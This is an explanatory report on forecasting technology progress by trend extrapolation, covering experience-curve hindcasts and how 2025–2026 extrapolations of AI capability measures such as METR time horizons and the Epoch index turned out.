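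Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of current production. Forecast errors differed about a tenth as much between laws as between technologies. The pooled results imply a typical error of about a factor of 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

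The extra parameter in the two combined laws seems to have made their forecasts worse overall. William Nordhaus's model, which includes both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but produced such large and erratic errors out of sample that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The other combined law forecast poorly over long horizons.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) found the same problem in forecasts of the chance that the best available level of a capability would advance in a given year. In most of the 19 test years, a model with four predictors drawn from the history of that level ranked cases by their likelihood of an advance more accurately than a model with twenty further indicators about the products on the market. When the larger model gave advances a high probability, they happened less often than it predicted.

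Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, but its forecasts were still only slightly better. When one law produced a large error, the other usually produced a similar one in the same direction.

### Wright's law needs a production forecast

Anyone using Wright's law to forecast prices must first forecast production, because actual production is known only in a hindcast. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, the price of battery packs has fallen by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year. At that pace, output would rise about 110-fold in ten years, so a price forecast for 2040 depends heavily on when the growth slows. Researchers usually model the slowdown with an S-curve,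 but this is also uncertain. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a 90% interval for solar electricity in 2050 whose upper bound is 16 times its lower bound.

The slope can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will drop from roughly $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing at its recent rate. A statistical test in the study shows that costs have fallen faster with experience since about 2010. A curve fitted in 2010 would therefore have underestimated the progress that followed.

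Forecasters also have to decide whose experience to count, because a factory in one country may or may not learn from factories elsewhere that make a different design. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, shows that different reasonable assumptions about this lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed learning rate.

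An attempt to apply Wright's law to AI prices would face all of these difficulties and would also lack a stable unit of output. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, but a token from a 2026 model is a different product from a token from a 2020 model. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while their prices fell. A forecaster would need a price for work of constant quality and an estimate of the total amount of that work AI systems have done.

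### Cost as a random walk

A least-squares fit treats each measurement as scatter around a fixed line. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20% dearer this year, the fitted line still predicts a return to the old trend next year. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that such shocks last. In their model, next year's cost starts from wherever this year's cost ended up:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

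Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. This model is called a random walk with drift. A K of 0.1 means a typical shock moves the cost up or down by about 10%.

To forecast, one takes the latest measurement and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. The estimate is the average of the past yearly changes. Everything between the first and last measurements cancels out of that average, leaving

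estimated μ = (last y − first y)/m

where m is the number of yearly changes. The same recipe works for a measure that rises. For the scores 10, 22, 38 and 84 used earlier to illustrate line fitting, the random walk starts at 84 and gives a forecast of 171 for the following year, compared with 164 from the least-squares line.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and the estimated drift will differ somewhat from the true one. After t years the error is

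error = t × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of t new shocks

Each new shock has variance K², so t independent shocks have variance K² × t. The estimated drift is an average of m changes and therefore has variance K²/m. Multiplying an error by t multiplies its variance by t², so a misestimated drift contributes K² × t²/m. Together these give

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

Suppose a forecaster has ten past yearly changes, a K of 0.5 and a five-year horizon. The variance is 0.25 × (5 + 25/10) = 1.875, so the standard deviation is 1.37. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing by e^1.37, or about 3.9. If the forecast is a cost of $10, the true cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between $2.50 and $39.

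The next table shows how the error grows with the horizon for the same technology.

| Years ahead (t) | Part from new shocks (t) | Part from misestimated drift (t²/m) | One standard deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 48 |

At first, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks. The error from misestimating the drift becomes equally large when the forecast horizon is as long as the record, and larger after that. Measuring more often doesn't improve the drift estimate, because it uses only the first and last points. In this model, ten years of monthly data give no better estimate of the drift than ten years of annual data, although they do give a better estimate of K.

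Forecasters must also estimate K from the same short record, which may by chance cover an unusually calm period. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With ten past changes, the correction is 9/7, which raises the factor in the example from 3.9 to 4.7. With five, the correction doubles the variance. With three, it is undefined because the denominator is zero.

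### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they estimated the drift and K from only the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool errors across products as different as beer and transistors, they divided each error by the technology's own estimated K.

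Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that aren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks add up instead of cancelling out. One possible cause is that many of the figures are yearly averages, which makes neighbouring changes resemble each other.

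They therefore let each year's shock carry over in part to the next:

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

The v terms are independent, and θ sets how much carries over. For long records and horizons, this carryover multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 gives 1.9, close to the missing factor of two. In the worked example, the full version of this correction raises the error factor from 3.9 to 5.9. Adding the small-sample correction raises it to about 7.5, although the combined formula is only approximate for a record of ten changes. The two-in-three range for the $10 forecast is then about $1.30 to $75.

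Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so getting the overall size of the corrected errors right isn't independent evidence for the theory. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The fit is still informative, because a single number matched the errors at 20 horizons, and the errors followed the bell-like distribution that the theory predicts.

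Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too high or too low. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data for this test. Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. The older data would not have helped if rates of progress changed often.

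The prediction intervals have also worked on a longer computing series. Tsai and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the actual counts for 2014 to 2018 fell inside the intervals, but four years is a short test after 44 years of data.

### Fast progress is harder to predict

Technologies that improve quickly also fluctuate more. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship. Their formula gives a K of 0.5, the value in the worked example, for a technology whose cost halves about every 13 months.

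The following table applies the simple error formula, without either correction, to five of their technologies. It assumes ten past changes and a forecast ten years ahead. The last column converts each error into years by dividing it by the yearly rate of improvement.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Predicted fall over ten years | Error factor | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
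| PVC plastic | 7% | 0.06 | 2-fold | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 90-fold | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 150-fold | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | 41 | 4.4 |

A forecast of the cost of DNA sequencing could easily be wrong by a factor of 41, while one for PVC would probably be within a third. But on trend, sequencing costs fall by a factor of 41 in under five years. Forecasters can therefore predict when a cost will reach a given level about as well for a fast-improving technology as for a slow one, even though their forecasts of the cost on a given date are far less accurate for the fast one.

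Farmer and Lafond applied their corrected formula to 33 years of price changes to forecast solar panel prices from 2013. Their central forecast was that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. They also gave a roughly 5% probability that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, so the range of their forecast was wide despite the long record of falling prices.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

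Trend extrapolation's wide error range is easier to accept if other methods do worse. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared two kinds of earlier forecast with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The first kind were ranges of likely costs given by specialists, and the second came from versions of Moore's law and Wright's law fitted to data from before the forecast date.

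The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Overconfidence seems to explain part of the experts' worse performance. In the forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues collected, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

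Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a shift in policies and markets towards clean technology across the energy sector. The same policies affected several of the technologies, so the six results are not fully independent. The comparison also extends only ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models generally outperform experts.

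Batteries are a more extreme example. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that experts forecast a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but battery packs reached that price in 2024. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Extrapolation can't be used for a technology that is too new to have a cost history. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues worked around this by asking experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation had to be customized, but not about cost. They then assigned each component a learning rate typical of older technologies with similar ratings. In a test on three kinds of solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped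 with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

Fye and colleagues (2013) found that, in their collection of past forecasts, quantitative methods such as extrapolation were the most accurate about when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

A much older set of forecasts suggests that steady trends help experts too. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

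Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was at least the second-best grade, which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of extreme overconfidence.

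Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than about half in every other field. Albright credits sustained trends for the higher accuracy in computing and communications. By 1967, the technologies behind them were already clearly getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Falling costs let more people experiment with these technologies, which kept the trends going.

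This explanation fits the record of transistors and memory chips, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results. It also does not explain how someone in 1967 could have known which trends would last. In *the future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that a forecaster in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in transport, new materials and drugs would have expected far more than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. On Kay's account, several fields had impressive trends in the 1960s, and most of those trends slowed down.

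Some of the failures had little to do with technical progress. Kay notes that automated grocery stores became feasible but people didn't want them. A trend in cost or performance can't predict whether people will want a product, which may be why some enthusiastic users of trends have poor records. The writer Dan Luu graded several futurists' predictions and gave Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, although Kurzweil's extrapolation of chess ratings had been almost exactly right. According to Luu, Kurzweil's methods included assuming that exponential progress would continue and reading the data optimistically.

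Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. Two reviews have thus found that computing was unusually predictable in the late twentieth century, but this doesn't show that it will remain so.

### Technologies without a long record

Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find on technologies with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, so a material that its maker abandoned after three years would be excluded. Many of the series came from earlier publications about experience curves, whose writers had reason to pick products whose costs clearly fell. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data are likely to have a strong sample bias for this reason.

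Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by removing 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines. They chose which ones to remove using each technology's full history. A forecaster halfway through that history wouldn't have had the later data, and might have extended a promising early trend that then stalled. The hindcasts therefore leave out many cases where extrapolation would have failed, and their errors probably understate the errors to expect when forecasting a technology whose future is still unknown.

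Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the sample. Errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way each time, so a few odd cases can't explain the pattern, but every half came from the same pool of surviving technologies. The three large studies also overlap heavily because they all rely mainly on one database from the Santa Fe Institute, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate samples would give.

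The technologies in the sample are also very different from AI. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as computer hardware. Most of the chemical series end in the early 1970s. Almost all the series measure cost, which companies can keep lowering for decades while the product stays the same. A forecaster can apply the random-walk formula to the logarithm of a time horizon, but these hindcasts can't establish that AI capability has the same kind of shocks.

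## How have extrapolations of AI capability turned out?

Some extrapolations of AI capability can now be checked because the dates they forecast have passed. Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Several bold forecasts for 2025 were too high, and the best-known forecasts for 2026 were too low.

An extrapolation can fail because the forecaster misjudged how fast the measure had been growing, or because the growth rate changed after the forecast. Better data can correct the first error, but a change that hasn't happened yet won't appear in past data. The measure can also keep rising as predicted but stop tracking the real-world ability people care about, in which case even a perfect forecast of the measure would be a poor guide to that ability.

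### METR's seven-month trend

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of leading models released since 2019. They found that the horizon doubled about every seven months and predicted that, within five years, AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. At that rate, reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months, until the middle of 2029.

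METR reports that the exponential trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The trend line was much too low. Starting from one hour in February 2025, it gives about seven and a half hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a human about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, the line was too low by a factor of about five. It would have reached 40 hours in January 2028, about 16 months after AI systems did.

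METR's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 162 to 223 days, which gives a range of roughly 6 to 11.5 hours for September 2026. The interval was too narrow because it covered only the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks and not a possible change in the growth rate.

### How the starting year changes the forecast

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that their forecast depended on the starting year of the data. When they fitted only the data from 2024 and 2025, the predicted date for AI to complete month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier. The faster trend was based on few models at that point, and they kept the longer record for their main forecast.

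In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger task set. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but growth since 2023 looked faster, with the estimated doubling time falling from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

The table applies these rates to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon was about five hours. A doubling time of d days gives a horizon of 5 × 2^(365/d) hours after one year. The 105-day row uses a doubling time of three and a half months, which lies between the two estimates for models since 2024.

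| Data used | Doubling time | Ten months later (September 2026) | One year later | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | 18 hours | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 35 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, between old and new estimates | 105 days | 36 hours | 56 hours | May 2027 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 52 hours | 86 hours | February 2027 |

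All four rows start from the same model, but their forecasts for late 2026 differ by a factor of almost five, and their predicted dates for month-long tasks differ by a year and a half.

The measured horizon of about a work week is closest to the 105-day row. Going from 5 to 40 hours in ten months takes three doublings, or one about every 100 days. Faisal gives METR's new estimate as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This agreement is less precise than it looks, because "about a work week" is a round figure and METR had added much longer tasks by then. The doubling time since Opus 4.5 would be 150 days if the true horizon on the old scale were 20 hours, and 75 days if it were 80 hours.

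A forecaster in early 2026 therefore did better by ignoring most of the record. In hindcasts on older technologies, by contrast, more history improved the forecasts. Those hindcasts excluded technologies whose trends had stalled. The recent rate could just as easily have been a short burst that ended in 2026.

### Measurement error or a real acceleration?

Some of the difference between the forecasts comes from measurement. The drop in the estimated doubling time since 2023, from 165 to 131 days, can't reflect faster progress, because both figures cover the same period and mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper.

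Estimates of individual models' time horizons have also changed. METR first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes and later at 121. In between, a revised version of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), put it at around 110. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. At a doubling time of 105 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress, so the mistake had little effect on the trend.

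In a larger check, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in November, treating the human completion times as uncertain instead of exact (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less robust. Counting failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

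This is reassuring about the estimated growth rate of horizons, but one possible bias remains untested. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. If so, their quick times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Measurement error of this size can't explain a fivefold miss. The growth rate seems to have risen in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's trend line since 2019 averaged a slow period and a fast one, so it underestimated later progress.

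The faster rate was still hard to recognize in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He judged that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before. METR's later revision made the acceleration look larger and earlier than he had thought.

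### A hindcast of the Epoch index

The ECI has risen more steadily than the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch's published scores allow a simple held-out test. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of 14.7 points a year. A forecaster who knew only those two scores would have predicted 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. Half that pace, roughly the index's rate before April 2024, would have given a forecast of 160.

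This close match is partly luck. A forecaster using the same method in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, would have found a rise of 17.6 points a year. That rate gives 157.5 for November 2025, which is 3.5 points too high, and about 172 for September 2026, which is off by about five months of progress. The starting point also matters, since o1-mini was a small model that scored well below the full o1 released three months later. And because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results can shift old scores, so a forecaster in 2025 would have seen slightly different numbers.

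The two measures roughly agree on the recent pace. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's estimate for the period since 2023. This agreement is weak confirmation, though, because both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, and a training method that helps mainly with such tasks would raise both.

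Data from inside the companies point to a further acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's records for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The change was much smaller at OpenAI, whose internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

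These figures include models that the companies haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks this argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. A company catching up with its rivals would accelerate even if the frontier as a whole did not.

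### Dated forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 on 14 January 2026, before she joined METR. She recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate a little because recent growth might have been faster.

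Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. METR's estimate was very noisy, so she gave more weight to the model having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast, so that forecast's range was low but not absurd. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since September, the best model's horizon will be near 80 hours at the end of December. That is above her January range but below the forecast she replaced it with. In retracting the January forecast, she moved in the right direction but may have gone too far. Lee had cautioned in April that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration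 was real or a statistical artifact.

Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated AI progress. They predicted an 80% horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026. This was a bold forecast at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the leading model at the end of 2025 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours in a result METR published in May, more than seven months earlier than forecast.

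Forecasts of rapid progress in 2025 overestimated its speed. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, six months later.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described how AI might automate AI research within about two years. Its fastest path for time horizons was superexponential, meaning that each doubling took less time than the one before. In a thread collected in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter compared the scenario's forecast for SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with actual results. The forecast was 85% by the end of August 2025, and the best score that month was 75%. Another commenter wrote that the superexponential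 line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The second commenter called this strong evidence against the model and doubted that any system would improve on GPT-5 eightfold before the end of the year.

The doubt was justified, since Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached the four-hour level just a few months after the scenario's date. In December 2025 the forecast looked wrong by a factor of nine, but by May 2026 its timing looked off by less than half a year. As with the cost of DNA sequencing, a small error in time was a large error in level, so the same forecast can look hopeless or quite good depending on which error is reported.

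By November 2026 some readers thought progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi wrote that METR's finding of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had returned to expecting an explosion in AI capability in 2027. However, his renewed confidence is not evidence that the forecast was accurate, and the twofold speedup is very uncertain, since METR's range is 1.3 to 3.

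### Do horizons on real work keep up?

All of these scores depend on the time horizon still measuring something useful. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the time horizon greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real research work and how quickly that is changing. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI agents, he estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long. He also calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

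The OpenAI data allow a rough test of his argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports how often agents completed tasks without help, with the tasks grouped by how long a person would probably need. METR's method can turn these success rates into time horizons. The calculation below assigns the two groups typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draws a logistic curve through their success rates.

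| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October matches Naam's 16 minutes, although he also adjusted his figure upward to allow for unclear or impossible assignments and faulty tools. The growth rate depends heavily on which horizon one uses. The 50% horizon, which METR uses for its main trend, doubled about every five months on real work at OpenAI. That is slower than METR's recent 3.6 months but faster than its original seven, and it would have seemed fast in 2025. The 80% horizon, on which Naam based his claim of slow growth, would take about 19 months to double, so he seems to be right on that measure.

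The 80% result is also the less reliable of the two. It extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, and each curve is fitted to only two success rates. High success rates are sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of tasks fail because of vague instructions or broken tools, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A model could then get much better at long tasks while its 80% horizon hardly changed.

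Despite that objection, the failures still matter to users, who have to deal with vague instructions and broken tools every day. Gary Marcus had made a related point in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that success half the time is a low bar and that a chart based on it doesn't measure reliability. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons on its own tasks have followed very similar trends. In OpenAI's data the two have diverged, with the 50% horizon rising from four times the 80% horizon in March to eight times in October.

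Changes in the work given to agents may explain part of this. *Research acceleration* (2026), a similar report that OpenAI had published in September, found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. METR gives every model the same tasks, but a company's staff choose what to delegate. Success rates rise more slowly than ability if staff delegate harder work as the agents improve, and faster if they learn which jobs suit an agent.

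The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write code for systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A shift towards monitoring would raise OpenAI's average even if no agent had improved.

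Naam's comparison of levels has a different weakness, because its two sets of human times aren't directly comparable. METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take company staff who know the code. Naam acknowledges that a field expert might be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. Correcting for that would reduce his 33-fold gap for OpenAI to about threefold. On the 50% horizon, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, and the same correction would reduce that gap to less than twofold. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so a substantial gap probably remains.

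Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had argued that METR's and Epoch's trends suggest very short timelines. The chart supports Hanania on the present level of ability. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because a fixed gap only delays exponential growth. If capability doubles every five months, an 18-fold gap closes in about 21 months. A growing gap would matter far more, but seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't establish whether the gap is growing.

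METR's November update also points to a gap in tasks that require judgement. Besides the unsuccessful attempts at designing new tests, Newsroom America reports that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cotra expects the time horizon to lose its meaning even for software. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job among colleagues, but they routinely divide a project of several months into tasks of a few weeks or less. If AI agents can divide projects this way, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of almost any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply with little change in the underlying ability. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project clearly enough might take two months. But dividing projects this way would make a forecast of year-long tasks depend on how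 well agents can plan and keep records, which nobody has measured over the period of METR's trend.

### The Remote Labor Index

Benchmark trends can also be compared with how well AI does freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

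Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the view that AI has improved only on artificial tests. Human evaluators decide whether the work is acceptable, so the projects don't have to produce an answer that a program can check. The odds of success also rose by a factor of 27 in only 13 months. Still, a freelance project has a written brief and a clear end, much like METR's tasks. It requires little of the knowledge about colleagues, old decisions and existing systems that an employee builds up, and OpenAI's researchers depend on that knowledge when they delegate work.

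The index is a poor basis for extrapolation. Its score rose more than sixteenfold in its first year and can't do so again, because it is capped at 100%. The record is also so short that a forecaster would have to guess whether the remaining projects are much harder than those agents can already do.

It is more useful for checking what a given time horizon means. METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week, and the model scored slightly higher on the ECI than Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's predecessor. But its work was acceptable on only about 21% of the projects, roughly half as many as Fable 5.2. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's ECI score to within a point and still have had little idea how many of these projects it could complete.

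## Can an S-curve show when AI progress will slow?

Every forecast in the previous section assumed that a measure of AI capability would keep growing at a steady or rising rate. Growth has to stop eventually, so some forecasters fit an S-curve instead. They could work out when progress will begin to slow if they could estimate the curve's ceiling from the data, but very different ceilings can fit the data almost equally well until growth has slowed noticeably.

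### Four growth curves

The logistic curve is the commonest S-curve:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the measured quantity, L is its ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. At t₀ the quantity is half of L, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

The Gompertz curve isn't symmetric. Its formula is

h(t) = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k sets how quickly growth dies away. The inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling, so the levelling-off takes longer than the rise. Both curves are older than technology forecasting. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, traces the Gompertz curve to an 1825 model of human mortality and the logistic curve to an 1838 model of population growth.

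The Fisher–Pry model applies the logistic curve to a new technology that is replacing an old one. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

The log odds on the left side rise in a straight line with slope k, which is the speed of the replacement, and t₀ is the date when the new technology has half the market. Suppose a new kind of engine goes from 1% of sales to 10% in ten years. Its log odds rise from −4.6 to −2.2, or 0.24 a year, so it should reach 50% about nine years later and 90% about nine years after that.

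The Bass model separates two reasons for buying a new product:

new buyers per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

N is the number of people who have already bought the product, and M is the number who ever will. The coefficient p covers people who buy on their own initiative, and q covers those who copy earlier buyers. With p = 0.02, q = 0.28 and a market of 1,000 households, 20 households a year buy at first. Sales rise to 79 a year once 400 households own the product, because there are more owners to copy, and fall to 27 a year when only 100 households have yet to buy.

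### What sets the ceiling?

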